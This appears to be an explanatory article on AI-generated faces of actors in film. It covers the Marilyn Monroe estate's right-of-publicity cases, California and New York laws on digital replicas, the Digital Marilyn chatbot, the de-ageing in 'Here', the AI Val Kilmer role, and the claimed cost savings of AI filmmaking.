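One opponent was the family of Sam Shaw, who photographed Monroe holding down her skirt over a subway grate. Case Briefs Co's *Shaw Family Archives v. Cmg Worldwide* describes the allegations against the family, which were that a Target store in Indianapolis had sold a T-shirt with Monroe's picture and the archive's name on the label, and that a website offered licences for her image. The family accused CMG of interfering with its licensing business, according to IBJ, the Indianapolis business paper.

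Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the Shaws in New York on 2 May 2007. She didn't need to decide where Monroe had lived, because even if California or Indiana law applied, a will can give away only what a person owns at death, and Monroe had owned no such right. Monroe's will covered all property to which she "shall be in any way entitled". ABA Journal's *Heirs of Marilyn Monroe Lose Photo Rights* reports that McMahon called this clause boilerplate and held that it couldn't include rights created 22 years later. If the right had arisen in 1985, it would have gone to relatives named in the statute, and Monroe's parents were dead by then.

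Twelve days later a federal court in California reached the same conclusion in the case brought by the archive of another photographer, Milton Greene.

### The Ninth Circuit, 2012

The estate went to the California legislature. Senator Sheila Kuehl replaced the contents of a bill about stem cells with provisions that were expressly meant to undo both rulings, which they named. The resulting law treated the right of publicity as having existed when a person died, however long ago, and let it pass under the general clause of a will. The California court reversed its ruling in January 2008. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, which represented the estate, reported the reversal in *The Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. CMG Worldwide* (2008).

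The victory lasted about seven months. The estate could now inherit a California right, but only if Monroe had been a Californian, and it had insisted for forty years that she wasn't. The court applied judicial estoppel, a rule that stops a party that has won with one position from later arguing the opposite. Judges ask whether the two positions clearly conflict, whether an earlier court accepted the first, and whether the switch would give the party an unfair advantage.

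On 30 August 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. The estate had argued that the statements of its own former executor, Frosch, were "riddled with blatant inaccuracies". That argument failed because if Frosch had misled the tax authorities, the estate had profited from it, and if he had been right, Monroe was domiciled in New York. Judge Wardlaw called it a "textbook case" for estoppel. The court also rejected CMG's Indiana claim, because Indiana's own rules pointed back to the law of Monroe's domicile.

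The judges decided the case on estoppel, without a trial on where Monroe had meant to live. Ochoa thinks the result would have been "far from clear" if they had considered the question afresh. He notes that the sentence barring the estate from suing others "similarly situated" went beyond what the case required, though he has no doubt that other defendants could rely on the ruling.

The Shaws won, but legal fees helped push their archive into bankruptcy in 2011. The archive then made Monroe's estate its exclusive agent for Shaw's photographs of her, in return for at least $3 million over five years. The deal ended the appeal against the Shaws' victory, so the New York federal appeals court never ruled.

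Lawyers haven't settled whether McMahon's reasoning about wills was right. When General Motors made the same argument in a case over Albert Einstein's face, another federal judge took a different view, according to Manatt's *Albert Einstein, Marilyn Monroe, and the Right of Publicity*. Ochoa (2021) records in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that the judge later limited Einstein's right of publicity to 50 years after death, but vacated that decision after the parties settled.

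### What is left to sell

The estate still had registered trademarks for "Marilyn Monroe" covering a wide range of goods, so a company selling similar goods under her name risked a lawsuit. If a court considered the name famous enough, the court could also block its use on unrelated goods. But a trademark doesn't give its owner control of every appearance of a face, and a film can use a name to identify its subject.

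Other states' laws may differ. Washington's publicity law applies to uses inside the state regardless of where the dead person lived. A trial judge struck it down in 2011, and the Ninth Circuit partly revived it in 2014. Advertisers running a national campaign would have to consider such laws.

Besides legal permission, Authentic can offer a buyer its public approval, a place in the centenary celebrations and some assurance that it won't sue. A carmaker launching an SUV could easily find those worth paying for, even if the estate would lose a dispute over Monroe's face.

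### New laws on replicas

Until recently, even a valid right of publicity gave an estate little power over films. California's older rule covered products and advertising but exempted plays, books, films and similar works of entertainment. Assembly Bill 1836, which the governor approved on 17 September 2024, added a separate rule for digital replicas in films and sound recordings.

New York's first law on the subject took effect on 29 May 2021. It protected dead performers only against replicas that appeared as fictional characters in scripted works, and only if the public was likely to think the estate had agreed. A clear disclaimer in the credits was a complete defence. An amendment signed on 11 December 2025 removed those limits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that the amendment also broadened the definition of a replica to include a real performance whose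 "fundamental character" has been materially altered.

The table compares the two laws as they apply to films. New York's term of protection and cut-off date come from Ochoa, and California's starting date comes from the law firm Davis+Gilbert. All other details come from the texts of the laws, California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024) and New York State Senate's *An act to amend the civil rights law* (2025).

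| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Current replica rule in force | 1 January 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| People covered | Anyone whose name or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | Performers who had their permanent home in New York and died on or after 29 May 2021 |
| Length of protection | 70 years after death | 40 years after death |
| Payment to the estate | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | $2,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus profits; punitive damages are possible |
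| What the user must know | No requirement stated | That it is a replica and that the rights holder has not authorised it |
| Showing the dead person as themselves | Allowed in a documentary, historical or biographical manner, unless the use is meant to create, and does create, the false impression of a real recording in which the person took part | Allowed, except in a live musical performance |

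Both states also exempt parody, satire, criticism, news and fleeting appearances, and allow "some degree of fictionalization" when a film shows the dead person as themselves. New York's earlier wording allowed fictionalization "regardless of" the degree, so a heavily fictionalized biography may now be at greater risk. Neither law defines how much fictionalization is too much.

### Does either law protect Monroe?

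New York's law doesn't cover Monroe, although her estate had lobbied in the state for years before it passed. She died 59 years too early, and the 2025 amendment didn't change the cut-off date. The law firm Weintraub's article *I See Dead People…Filing Lawsuits in New York* (2021) concluded that the original law did nothing for her. Ochoa believes that excluding people who had already died was an important part of the compromise that persuaded Hollywood's trade association to stop opposing the bill.

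The question is harder under California law. The state's statute expressly covers people who died before 1985, and its 70-year term would run until August 2032 for Monroe. Unlike New York's, its definition of a dead personality doesn't mention where the person lived. Monroe's estate could argue that the 2024 law protects her whenever somebody uses a replica of her in California, and could point out that the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to interpret the California statute.

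The argument is probably weak. The statute already reached back before 1985 when the estate lost in 2012, and the judges still looked to the law of Monroe's home state. The new rule is in the same section and requires consent from the same owners, but no court appears to have ruled on a Monroe replica under it.

Even if the law did cover her and Gyllenhaal had used the AI face without asking, the biographical exception would be a good defence, because *Flesh Impact* shows Monroe as herself and draws on her life. Since the film also shows her alive at 100, few viewers would mistake it for a recording she took part in. The estate could reply that a film in which Monroe lives long enough to charge an electric SUV contains more than the "some" fiction the exception allows.

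In California, a company's sponsorship doesn't by itself turn a film into an advertisement, but the older rule on advertising can still apply if the use of a dead person's likeness is connected directly enough to selling the product. Innocean's clip of Monroe stepping out of the SUV would have been much more open to a legal claim than Gyllenhaal's film if Genesis had released it as a commercial.

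The California statute also appears to contain a drafting mistake. One clause limits liability to acts inside the state, then describes those acts as uses on products or in advertising. The legislature didn't add films to that clause when it created the film rule. Read literally, the clause could cancel much of the new protection, although a court would probably look for a reading that gives the 2024 law some effect. *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* (Hilfer, 2026) says a presidential executive order has left it unclear whether federal law will override New York's new rules.

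Under the publicity laws of New York and California alone, Genesis probably didn't need the estate's permission to use Monroe's face, but it had good commercial reasons to get it.

### Digital Marilyn

The estate had already approved a much more ambitious AI Monroe. On 8 March 2024, at the SXSW festival in Austin, the company Soul Machines showed Digital Marilyn, a talking likeness made in partnership with Authentic. The idea of a digital Monroe dates back to at least 2012, when the Ninth Circuit's opinion mentioned plans for a holographic version who would work as a performer, spokesperson and "cultural pundit".

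Digital Marilyn was a chatbot with a face, and it answered users' speech in real time in an imitation of Monroe's voice and style. License Global's *Soul Machines to Unveil Digital Marilyn Monroe at SXSW 2024* (2024) reports that the chatbot used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. It also used a camera and microphone to assess the user's emotions and adjust its response, according to ETCentric's *Soul Machines Aims for Photorealistic Marilyn Monroe Chatbot*. Unlike face replacement, which would still have relied on Johnson's performance, Digital Marilyn had no performer, and software generated its words.

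Soul Machines promised fans a "genuine connection". Its chief executive, Greg Cross, also hoped the demonstration would start conversations about using the character as a brand ambassador. The Marilyn Report's *Marilyn’s Estate Unveils Controversial ‘Monroebot’* (2024) couldn't establish how the audience at the first, invitation-only showing had reacted. Press coverage elsewhere was often hostile. An article reposted as Kowatek's *AI Marilyn Monroe adds to the list of dead celebrities* complained that companies kept making such things "despite the obvious ethical issues", and Fox News asked experts about the ethics of using a dead star this way.

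NZ Herald's *Founders Greg Cross and Mark Sagar out* reported that the company had raised more than US$135 million, but that it had cut its staff from 253 to 70 and both founders had left. By February 2026 it was in receivership, meaning an outsider had taken control of its assets on behalf of a lender. In April, NBR's *Soul Machines owes $19.5m in receivership* (2026) put its debts at more than $19.5 million. It is unclear whether any brand ever hired Digital Marilyn, whether the character still runs anywhere, or who now controls the software. The company mainly sold virtual customer-service workers, so its failure is weak evidence about demand for Monroe, but it does show that an estate can hand a star's likeness to a partner that may not be around to look after it.

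### Consent from someone else

At the Venice forum, the Italian director Giuseppe Tornatore, who made *Cinema Paradiso*, called for limits on recreating the dead. *Venezia 83, Clooney teme l'AI in politica* (Mogavero, 2026) gives the fullest account of his remarks. Tornatore said he would find it fascinating to direct Buster Keaton, but he distrusted the promise of artificial immortality. He was most uneasy about families talking to a digital version of someone they have lost. He also mentioned Val Kilmer, whose heirs can agree to new uses of his image. Kilmer, however, had been cast in *As Deep as the Grave* while he was alive and then became too ill to work (Guzmán, 2026, *The AI revolution*). Monroe is not known to have agreed to anything comparable.

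Estates have a case for controlling a dead star's likeness, because somebody has to answer film-makers' requests and an owner can turn down a degrading project that a stranger would make. Dana Carpenter of Authentic said that Digital Marilyn would let "multiple generations of fans" engage with Monroe in a new way. Other rights holders have made similar choices. ISPR's *AI-generated Marilyn Monroe chatbot can hold an extended conversation* (2024) mentions an AI voice of Jimmy Stewart reading a bedtime story and a planned film with a recreated Edith Piaf. Marentic went further, saying that *Flesh Impact* reconsidered Monroe's story "the way she would have wanted".

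That last claim is hard to accept from people with something to sell. Monroe did want serious roles, but that doesn't mean she would have wanted somebody else to act with her face. When money depended on where Monroe had meant to live, her estate's representatives gave one answer for forty years and then switched to the other. Authentic wasn't a party to that case, but it also earns more by approving uses of her image than by refusing them.

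A photograph of Monroe, even one sold on boxer shorts, at least reproduces something she did, while a digital replica gives her new expressions or words. An actress playing her does that too, and *Flesh Impact* invents freely, but the audience can see that the choices belong to Johnson or Burstyn. That is harder to see with an AI face, and a chatbot has no performer at all. This is a better ethical objection to replicas than Monroe's death alone, which would also rule out ordinary biographical films. In 2023 Zelda Williams, the daughter of Robin Williams, called attempts to recreate dead people's voices and faces "disturbing".

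Taking the decision away from estates wouldn't give the dead any say in it. The Ninth Circuit, ruling against an estate that wanted exclusive control, closed its opinion with a line from Monroe's memoir: "I knew I belonged to the Public and to the world". But if nobody owns her publicity rights, a company with no connection to her can make an AI Monroe too, and in most of the cases Tornatore worries about, nobody has legal standing to refuse on her behalf.

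## Here and As Deep as the Grave: two films made with AI faces

Gyllenhaal judged one model on one short film. Two feature films that kept their AI faces help to show how far her result applies elsewhere. Robert Zemeckis's *Here* (2024) made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look decades younger. *As Deep as the Grave*, which has not reached cinemas yet, gives a large role to an AI version of Val Kilmer, who died in April 2025 without filming any of it. Keeping an AI face proves only that the film-makers were satisfied or had no other way to finish, so outside opinions of the result matter too.

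### Hanks and Wright with their own younger faces

*Here* adapts a graphic novel by Richard McGuire and takes place in one living room, filmed by a camera that never moves. Hanks and Wright play a couple from their teens into old age, and the film also makes Paul Bettany and Kelly Reilly younger. The AI work on all four totals 53 "character minutes", according to *‘Here’* (2024), an article in the visual-effects magazine befores & afters. The unit presumably counts each face separately, so a minute with both Hanks and Wright made young would count as two. Some shots last up to four minutes, and the film-makers couldn't cut around a mistake. A missed mark meant doing the whole scene again, according to the interview *Tom Hanks and Robin Wright Open a New Box*.

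The visual effects supervisor, Kevin Baillie, ruled out conventional computer graphics as too slow and too expensive for so much screen time. In 2022 he paid several companies to make Hanks, then in his mid-sixties, look 25 in a scene from the script. The winner was Metaphysic, a London start-up with about 15 staff that had put an AI Elvis Presley on the television contest *America's Got Talent*. *Behind the scenes* (Pennington, 2024) puts the whole film's budget at $50 million, but nobody appears to have published the cost of the AI work. Metaphysic says the studio wouldn't have approved the film if the technique had not been cost-effective. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but Baillie's reasons for choosing AI support the claim.

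### Metaphysic's workflow

Metaphysic followed the usual steps of face replacement, except that each new face was the actor's own from earlier in life. The team collected films, interviews, family photographs and press pictures. Software picked Hanks out of his old films and sorted his expressions, head positions and lighting into a dataset. The team couldn't get the rights to every title it wanted, but Jo Plaete, who led Metaphysic's work, told Pennington this was normal. The studio, Sony, arranged permission to use the actors' likenesses, and Plaete said the trained models stay within the project.

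Staff then trained models for particular ages. fxguide's *fxpodcast #379* lists five ages for Hanks, four for Wright and two each for Bettany and Reilly. Plaete said a model could easily produce "Tom's brother or cousin" instead of Hanks. When that happened, the team changed the pictures, the training or the network's design. During the shoot, they also filmed each actor briefly in the scene's lighting, with some extra poses and expressions, so that the models could learn how the face looked in that light.

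The live preview impressed the crew most. A single video cable ran from the main camera through a hole in the side of the stage to a cabin, where four Metaphysic staff ran the system on graphics processors too loud to keep near the actors. The software found the faces in each frame and matched each one to an actor. It then generated a younger face for each actor, matched its colour and detail to the shot, and sent the finished picture back to the set. Plaete allowed 100 to 200 milliseconds for the whole process, and the team met that limit by training models at lower resolution.

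Zemeckis had two monitors, one showing the raw picture and the other the young faces. The second ran late, by about six frames in Baillie's account and four in Pennington's. Six is more likely, because Baillie remembers shifting the sound by six frames to match the lips during playback. After a take, Hanks would run behind the monitors to watch himself, and he might decide he had shuffled, needed to stand straighter or had overacted his youth. *Time-Traveling VFX*, by Baillie and Plaete, also describes a "Youth Mirror" that showed Hanks and Wright their younger faces as they rehearsed. Wright told Baillie that she had been struggling to bring innocence back into her expression, and that an early clip of herself at 25 helped.

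For the finished film, Metaphysic used larger models that took about a second per frame. At that speed, one machine could process 53 minutes of film in about 21 hours. Plaete, who was used to conventional graphics, spoke of 25 hours of rendering for that kind of work.

Artists then corrected the acting shot by shot. The models sometimes turned an older actor's drooping eyelid into a squint, or got the lips wrong on a quick "P". Staff whom Plaete calls "neural animators" used sliders to make small adjustments to the network's output, such as opening an eye, strengthening an expression or changing where a character was looking. Baillie compared this to the last 2% of work on a conventional digital face, and said AI completed the first 98% ten times as fast.

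The models couldn't handle some shots. When two de-aged characters kissed, artists painted out the nearer face, generated the one behind it, and put the nearer person back on top. When an actor turned too far from the camera, the artists attached the last good AI face to a rough 3D head and used that for the rest of the turn. The crew had also filmed 10% extra around the edges of the final frame so the software could find a face before it came into view.

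Metaphysic needed a different method to age Wright, because there were no pictures of her in her eighties. It filmed two older women with a similar facial structure, combined that footage with artificially aged pictures of Wright, and applied the result over prosthetic make-up. In principle, a production could create a 100-year-old Monroe the same way, though there is no evidence that Gyllenhaal's team considered it. Sound companies also made the actors' voices younger.

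### How Here fared, and what has changed since

*Here* received mixed reviews and, according to fxguide, did not do especially well at the box office. The faces were better received than the film, at least among writers who follow the technology. PetaPixel's *This is The Insane De-Aging Tech Used in Tom Hanks’ Movie ‘Here’* (2025) called the technology a leap forward. *'Forrest Gump' Couple Tom Hanks and Robin Wright*, from AARP, an American organisation for older people, described the effect as "spectacularly convincing". Some early reviewers objected to both the effect and the fixed camera. Wright disagreed and called the film "simple and beautiful and real and human". The story, the camera and the faces all drew complaints, so it is hard to tell from the poor reception whether the AI weakened the acting.

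The tools have since become faster and easier to set up. Luo and colleagues' system needs only one consumer graphics card, and MYSTIQUE needs no new model for each actor. Fast movement is still difficult, however. befores & afters' *Need to do a face swap?* (2025) describes a ballet production with about 100 face-replacement shots, totalling more than 20 minutes, in which the dancers spun quickly and hair fell across their faces. Many such tools learn mostly from faces seen from the front, so the effects company Afterparty VFX combined AI with computer-graphics models of the actors' faces and much conventional compositing. A dancer presumably gave the underlying performance in many of these shots, which makes the production a closer parallel to Monroe and Johnson than *Here* is, although the difficulty lay more in the dancing than in quiet emotion.

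### Val Kilmer's unfilmed role

The director Coerte Voorhees wrote the part of Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, for Kilmer. The film follows the archaeologists Ann and Earl Morris, who excavated in Arizona in the 1920s. Kilmer had throat cancer and was too ill to come to the set, although his name was on a call sheet. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) explains that filming began in New Mexico in autumn 2020 and that the production went ahead without the character instead of recasting the role. The Vladar Company's *As Deep As The Grave*, the co-producer's own account, says the priest's scenes were cut during editing because there was no money to go back and film more. Both accounts could be true if the crew had filmed the other actors' side of some scenes. The film-makers later decided the story didn't work without the priest.

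How the filmmakers made the AI Kilmer is still largely unknown. His family supplied pictures of him when he was younger, and the production added footage from his later years. DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster, also mentions voice recordings. The priest has tuberculosis, so the film can use a voice that reflects Kilmer's own, which surgery had permanently damaged. According to The Journal's *Val Kilmer to return to the big screen via AI* (2026), Voorhees and his brother John, the producer, gave no technical details when they presented the trailer in April and called the process only "painstaking".

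They don't appear to have said whether another actor performed the priest's movements and lines. If someone did, the film uses a form of face replacement, and the AI could preserve or spoil that actor's performance. If nobody did, the acting came from software and the people directing it. Coerte Voorhees avoided calling it a Kilmer performance and said that "Val Kilmer influenced this performance". The brothers also compared it to Kilmer playing Jim Morrison in *The Doors*. Kilmer decided how Morrison should move and speak in that film, but nobody has said who made those decisions for the AI Kilmer.

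In April the director said Kilmer was on screen for one hour and 17 minutes, and by December he was cutting the film down from a reported four and a half hours. If the 77 minutes referred to that long version, Kilmer appears in a bit more than a quarter of it, and his final screen time will probably be shorter. Money was one reason for using AI, but the budget for the AI work is not public, so it's unclear whether it was done cheaply.

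### What the Kilmers agreed to

Kilmer's estate gave permission, received payment and provided material, and his children Mercedes and Jack supported the idea. The film-makers say they followed the rules of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. If a performer didn't consent before death, those rules require consent from an authorised representative or the union, according to the Associated Press's *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* (2026).

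It is less clear what Kilmer himself agreed to. He certainly accepted the role, and Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, writes that he also approved the AI performance. Celebitchy's *Val Kilmer’s daughter defends her father’s appearance as an AI avatar* likewise supposes that the film-makers took the idea to Kilmer. But according to Newsday, the brothers say they raised it with his children. Mercedes Kilmer's remarks fall somewhere between these accounts. In an April television interview quoted in TheWrap's *Val Kilmer’s Daughter Defends Late Actor’s AI Film Performance*, she said that AI began as a way for her father to overcome his illness, and that he then saw "a chance to actually set a precedent". His interest in the technology is well documented, since he had already used a computer-made version of his voice. A specific agreement to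 let software perform 77 minutes of a film would be stronger evidence, but the production doesn't seem to have published one.

The interviewers also asked her about AI versions of Monroe and James Dean. She doubted that she could speak to that "because my dad knew about this project". Her defense of the film thus depends on what Kilmer knew and wanted while he was alive, which no estate can supply for Monroe. She said she wouldn't "necessarily" put him in another film without his permission, although The A.V. Club reports that the family may eventually allow video games based on characters he created.

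### Reactions before release

The finished film has no reviews because it isn't out. The brothers had hoped to release it in 2026, but on 3 December ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) reported that the production company now expects a 2027 release. So far critics and the public have seen only a trailer and a three-minute scene.

Critics who wrote about the trailer's technique gave it poor reviews. World of Reel said Kilmer's eyes had "an eerie lack of presence". Futurism's *Walking Dead* (2026) noted that a deep hood conveniently kept his face in shadow in one clip, and that other shots looked heavily sharpened.

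The December scene seems to answer the complaint about shadows. It shows Kilmer half-naked in daylight, in a fight, in close-up and in conversation. Outlaw found no extra fingers or other familiar signs of AI, and thought the whole figure looked coherent. Viewers online disagreed about the acting. One called it "empty and soulless", another had no interest in a computer's version of an actor he loved, and some wrote that they wouldn't have known the difference. Coerte Voorhees told a conference that it could be "an *Avatar* moment or a *Star Wars* moment". The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) treats this claim as a joke and argues that audiences should grieve instead.

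These reactions, both good and bad, are weak evidence. The production chose the scene, which lasts three minutes out of 77, presumably because it was among the best. Everybody also knew beforehand that Kilmer was dead and the figure was AI, which makes it easy to find the eyes empty.

### Why the results might differ

| | Monroe test | *Here* | *As Deep as the Grave* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Monroe in her thirties | The actors' own at other ages | Kilmer at several ages |
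| Performance underneath | Dakota Johnson's | The same actors' | Not disclosed |
| Source material | Licensed Monroe films | Films, interviews, photos and new footage from the set | Family archive, late footage, photos and voice recordings |
| Consent | Estate approved the project; terms for an AI face unknown | Living actors who took part | Estate and children; Kilmer had accepted the role |
| AI on screen | None in the finished film | 53 character minutes | 77 minutes as of April |
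| Cost of AI work | Unknown | Unknown, in a $50 million film | Unknown |
| Outcome | Director dropped it | Released, with mixed reviews | Unreleased; clips divided viewers |

The most obvious difference between *Here* and the Monroe test is that Hanks acted under his own face, while Johnson acted under Monroe's. Plaete told Pennington that an actor's facial anatomy and way of producing an expression stay the same with age. Gyllenhaal's team had the harder job because, with a double, the artists must first correct the structure of the face, and the casting has to be right.

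*Here* provides a rough comparison of the two situations. During the 2022 test, the crew hired a couple of doubles to repeat the performance Hanks had just given, hoping to avoid de-ageing his arms, neck and ears. The doubles acted to Hanks's voice, and he helped direct them. According to Baillie, it was obvious that "it wasn't Tom", and the production dropped the idea. The scene and the intended face stayed the same while the performer changed, which is about as close to an experiment as film-making usually gets. But the test was tiny, the people judging it knew who was who, and the doubles may have been weaker actors than Hanks.

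That result supports Gyllenhaal, though Baillie missed the star whose face he was trying to show, while she missed the actress underneath. Both complaints would make sense if much of what people recognise as a person's acting lies in how their face moves. With Monroe's face on Johnson's movements, the audience may not fully see either woman. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the anatomy Plaete describes.

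However, using the actor's own face doesn't guarantee a convincing result. World of Reel saw the same empty eyes in *The Irishman*, which used digital effects to make Robert De Niro look younger in his own performance. A strong live performance can't be enough by itself either, because Gyllenhaal thought very highly of the one she had and still dropped the AI version of Monroe.

The amount of footage probably explains less. Metaphysic had decades of footage of Hanks and could film him again during the shoot, and Kilmer's family shared its archive. But Monroe also made plenty of films, which show her at about the age the flashbacks needed, though the team may have licensed only a few.

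Whether the actors can see the result while they perform may matter more. Hanks and Wright could see their young faces as they worked and adjust their bodies and expressions to match. Johnson was probably acting for her own face, since the AI test seems to have come later. Metaphysic also had specialists who could notice when a look had become a squint and correct it. Nobody has said whether the Monroe team had anyone like that. A production with both a live view for the actor and such specialists might get a better Monroe from the same model.

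The stories also differed in how much they needed an AI face. *Here* follows one couple through their lives in one room, and casting different actors at 20 and 60 would have interrupted that, so the AI face solved a real problem. *Flesh Impact* had no such problem, since Gyllenhaal's casting didn't depend on resemblance. Another actor could have played Father Fintan, because few viewers will know what the historical priest looked like, but the film-makers and the family wanted Kilmer.

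So Gyllenhaal's verdict doesn't hold for AI faces in general. An experienced director used them for most of an hour in *Here*, in emotional scenes, and at least some viewers found them convincing. The little evidence from *Here* about putting a dead star's face on another performer supports her verdict. *As Deep as the Grave* could change that, but only if the film-makers explain whether anybody was acting underneath the AI face.

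All of this depends on the opinions of directors, suppliers, critics and online commenters. A controlled test would show one group of viewers the original take and another the AI version, without telling either group about the AI, and ask both what the character was feeling and how strongly. No published experiment appears to have done this with scenes from a feature film. The closest is the emotion test by Cheng and colleagues, which used still pictures and software instead of an audience. The material for a controlled test already exists, since every de-aged shot in *Here* began as an ordinary recording of Hanks or Wright, and Gyllenhaal's team had both versions of Johnson.

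## Gyllenhaal's warning about cheap AI films

Gyllenhaal also made an economic argument at the Venice forum that didn't depend on how well the AI Monroe turned out. People had told her that a film costing $40 million would soon cost $4 million with AI, and perhaps one day $40,000. If such a film is good enough to sell, she asked, "who's gonna give you $10 million to do it the old way?" She answered "Nobody", then allowed for a "tiny, tiny little market", in remarks The A.V. Club took from Variety. She didn't say who gave her the figures or how they worked them out.

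Her conclusion follows only if costs fall roughly that far, audiences accept the films, and financiers choose by cost. She set a low bar for quality, saying "You can efficiently make an ok movie, probably at some point," according to Screen Daily. Her question was about a modest traditional film with a $10 million budget, which would compete with an AI film that costs $4 million but looks like a $40 million one. Even if the AI film cost twice the forecast, it would still be cheaper.

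### What producers say they saved

One of the best-known figures comes from Netflix. Its Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta* (2025) shows a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, which the creators made with Eyeline Studios, a group inside Netflix. Co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said AI helped them finish the sequence ten times faster than traditional effects tools would have, IBC reports. That figure measures time, not money, and covers a single sequence. Sarandos also said the show could not have afforded the scene by conventional means, so AI added a scene but didn't necessarily reduce the budget, which Film Stories puts at $15 million.

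In July 2026 Sarandos claimed that Netflix had produced 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage for *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary, "twice as fast and at half the cost" (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). He gave no dollar figure and didn't describe the conventional version he was comparing it to. Netflix also said its partners had used generative AI on 300 titles so far that year, mostly in post-production, for things like crowds and historical battles.

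Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season of Amazon's biblical series *House of David*, said each cost less than $5 million, when studios had expected $12 million to $15 million. The Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* adds that the show's creator, Jon Erwin, declined to disclose the budget. If Thomas is right, the show cost 58% to 67% less than expected. But the $12 million to $15 million was only an estimate, and Thomas didn't separate what AI saved from other savings, such as those from filming partly in Los Angeles instead of entirely in Greece.

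Erwin told Wired that the cost of the AI shots was "minuscule" compared with traditional effects. The second season had between 350 and 400 of them, according to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*. Runway says its tools saved five months of post-production on the first season, but it is a software company that sells those tools. Its page gives that season's length as 432 minutes over eight episodes. If second-season episodes were about as long, two of them would add up to a 108-minute feature film for just under $10 million, the price Gyllenhaal put on making a film the old way.

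Erwin went further with *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-episode prequel starring Ben Kingsley. He filmed it in one week on a Los Angeles soundstage with a crew of 100, and estimates that the preparation alone would once have taken six months. He thinks such work can cost "less than 30%" of the usual price, but he hasn't published this budget either. He used AI to make Kingsley look younger, but not for the acting, because faces and their tiny expressions are "so intricate". Gyllenhaal had reached a similar view after her own test.

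The only disclosed saving bigger than tenfold comes from *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy that 15 people in Kazakhstan made entirely with video generators. Higgsfield, whose platform they used, says the film cost about $500,000 and that a comparable conventional film would cost about $50 million. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* says Higgsfield made it to promote its technology to Hollywood. It also corrects reports that the film premiered at the Cannes festival; Higgsfield showed it at a side event nearby.

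Computing accounted for $400,000 of the cost. The remaining $100,000 comes to less than $7,000 for each member of the team. That might pay for the 14 days spent generating the footage, but probably not for the writing and planning as well. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggests that the budget reflects only what it cost, or would cost, to generate the clips on Higgsfield's platform. Nearly all the clips went unused. The team generated 16,181 clips to get the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes, according to The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*. At about 15 seconds each, the clips come to some 67 hours of video.

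In 2025, *Critterz*, an animated feature planned around OpenAI's tools, had the much less dramatic target of being made in nine months for under $30 million. Pixar can spend about $200 million on a film, but Creative Bloq's *Will OpenAI's Critterz make or break AI filmmaking?* notes that some conventional animated films have cost less than *Critterz*.

### Where $36 million would have to come from

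The table below gives an invented budget for a $40 million film, to show how much these savings could reduce the total. Erwin's 70% saving applies to sets and effects, and Netflix's 50% saving applies to post-production. Cast and crew costs stay the same because none of these producers has given a percentage saving for them.

| Part of the budget | Conventional cost | Saving applied | Cost with AI | Cost after a tenfold cut |
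|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast | $10m | None | $10m | $1m |
| Crew | $12m | None | $12m | $1.2m |
| Sets and locations | $7m | 70% | $2.1m | $0.7m |
| Effects | $7m | 70% | $2.1m | $0.7m |
| Post-production | $4m | 50% | $2m | $0.4m |
| Total | $40m | | $28.2m | $4m |

The film now costs about 30% less, but that is still far more than $4 million. Sets, effects and post-production alone come to $6.2 million, so the film would cost more than $4 million even if everybody on it worked for free. A shorter shoot would reduce the wage bill, as *Moses* suggests, but even cutting every cost by 70%, including the actors' fees, would leave $12 million. A second 70% cut would bring the cost down to $3.6 million, and getting it below $40,000 would take six such cuts in total.

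*Hell Grind* avoids this problem because it has no sets, cameras or filmed actors. On present evidence, a tenfold saving is possible for a film that a small team generates, but not for one that has a normal cast and crew and uses AI to help. Even *Hell Grind* spent ten times $40,000 on computing alone. That cost could fall quickly, since better models would produce fewer unusable clips and computing may get cheaper. Creative Bloq's writer thought the idea of a generated feature had been "fairly risible" only a few months earlier.

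### Will people pay to watch, and who will pay to make?

Viewers have accepted AI scenery around real actors. *House of David* has reached 44 million people worldwide, according to the Miami Herald. Its production company says the second season attracted more than half a million subscriptions to its channel in three weeks, although the channel was offering a free trial.

There is much less evidence that people will pay for a film without actors. TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film ‘Hell Grind’ Wants to Teach You* reports that the film's visuals impressed some viewers but critics found the plot nonsensical. Higgsfield doesn't seem to have published any ticket sales, and because the film advertises the company's software, it doesn't need to sell tickets.

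A Gallup poll found that 55% of Americans think any use of AI in creative work makes for worse art, according to *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival* (Angelo, 2026). But people can act on that opinion only if they know a film used AI, and they often guess. Duke University describes calls to boycott *Stop! That! Train!* after an early reviewer thought some shots looked artificial. The director replied that there were "ZERO shots conceived by AI", which doesn't rule out that AI helped produce them. Reactions like this give producers a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Mike Bennion, a British AI film-maker, told Angelo that a Hollywood production short of cash had recently asked him to fill the gap with AI, and that he was "sworn to secrecy" about its name.

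The 2026 box office makes it hard to believe that financiers choose films by cost alone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that *Obsession*, a horror film by the 26-year-old Curry Barker, cost less than $1 million and had taken $333.3 million worldwide by its sixth weekend. The other film driving ticket sales that month was *Toy Story 5*. Very cheap horror films have made large profits for decades, yet studios still pay for expensive films. Financiers also consider what a film might earn, and some of the highest earners are very expensive.

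Expensive films can also fail. Gyllenhaal's studio film, *The Bride!*, was "flailing" on its opening weekend in March, according to Fortune (2026). A result like that gives a studio good reason to look for cheaper ways to make films.

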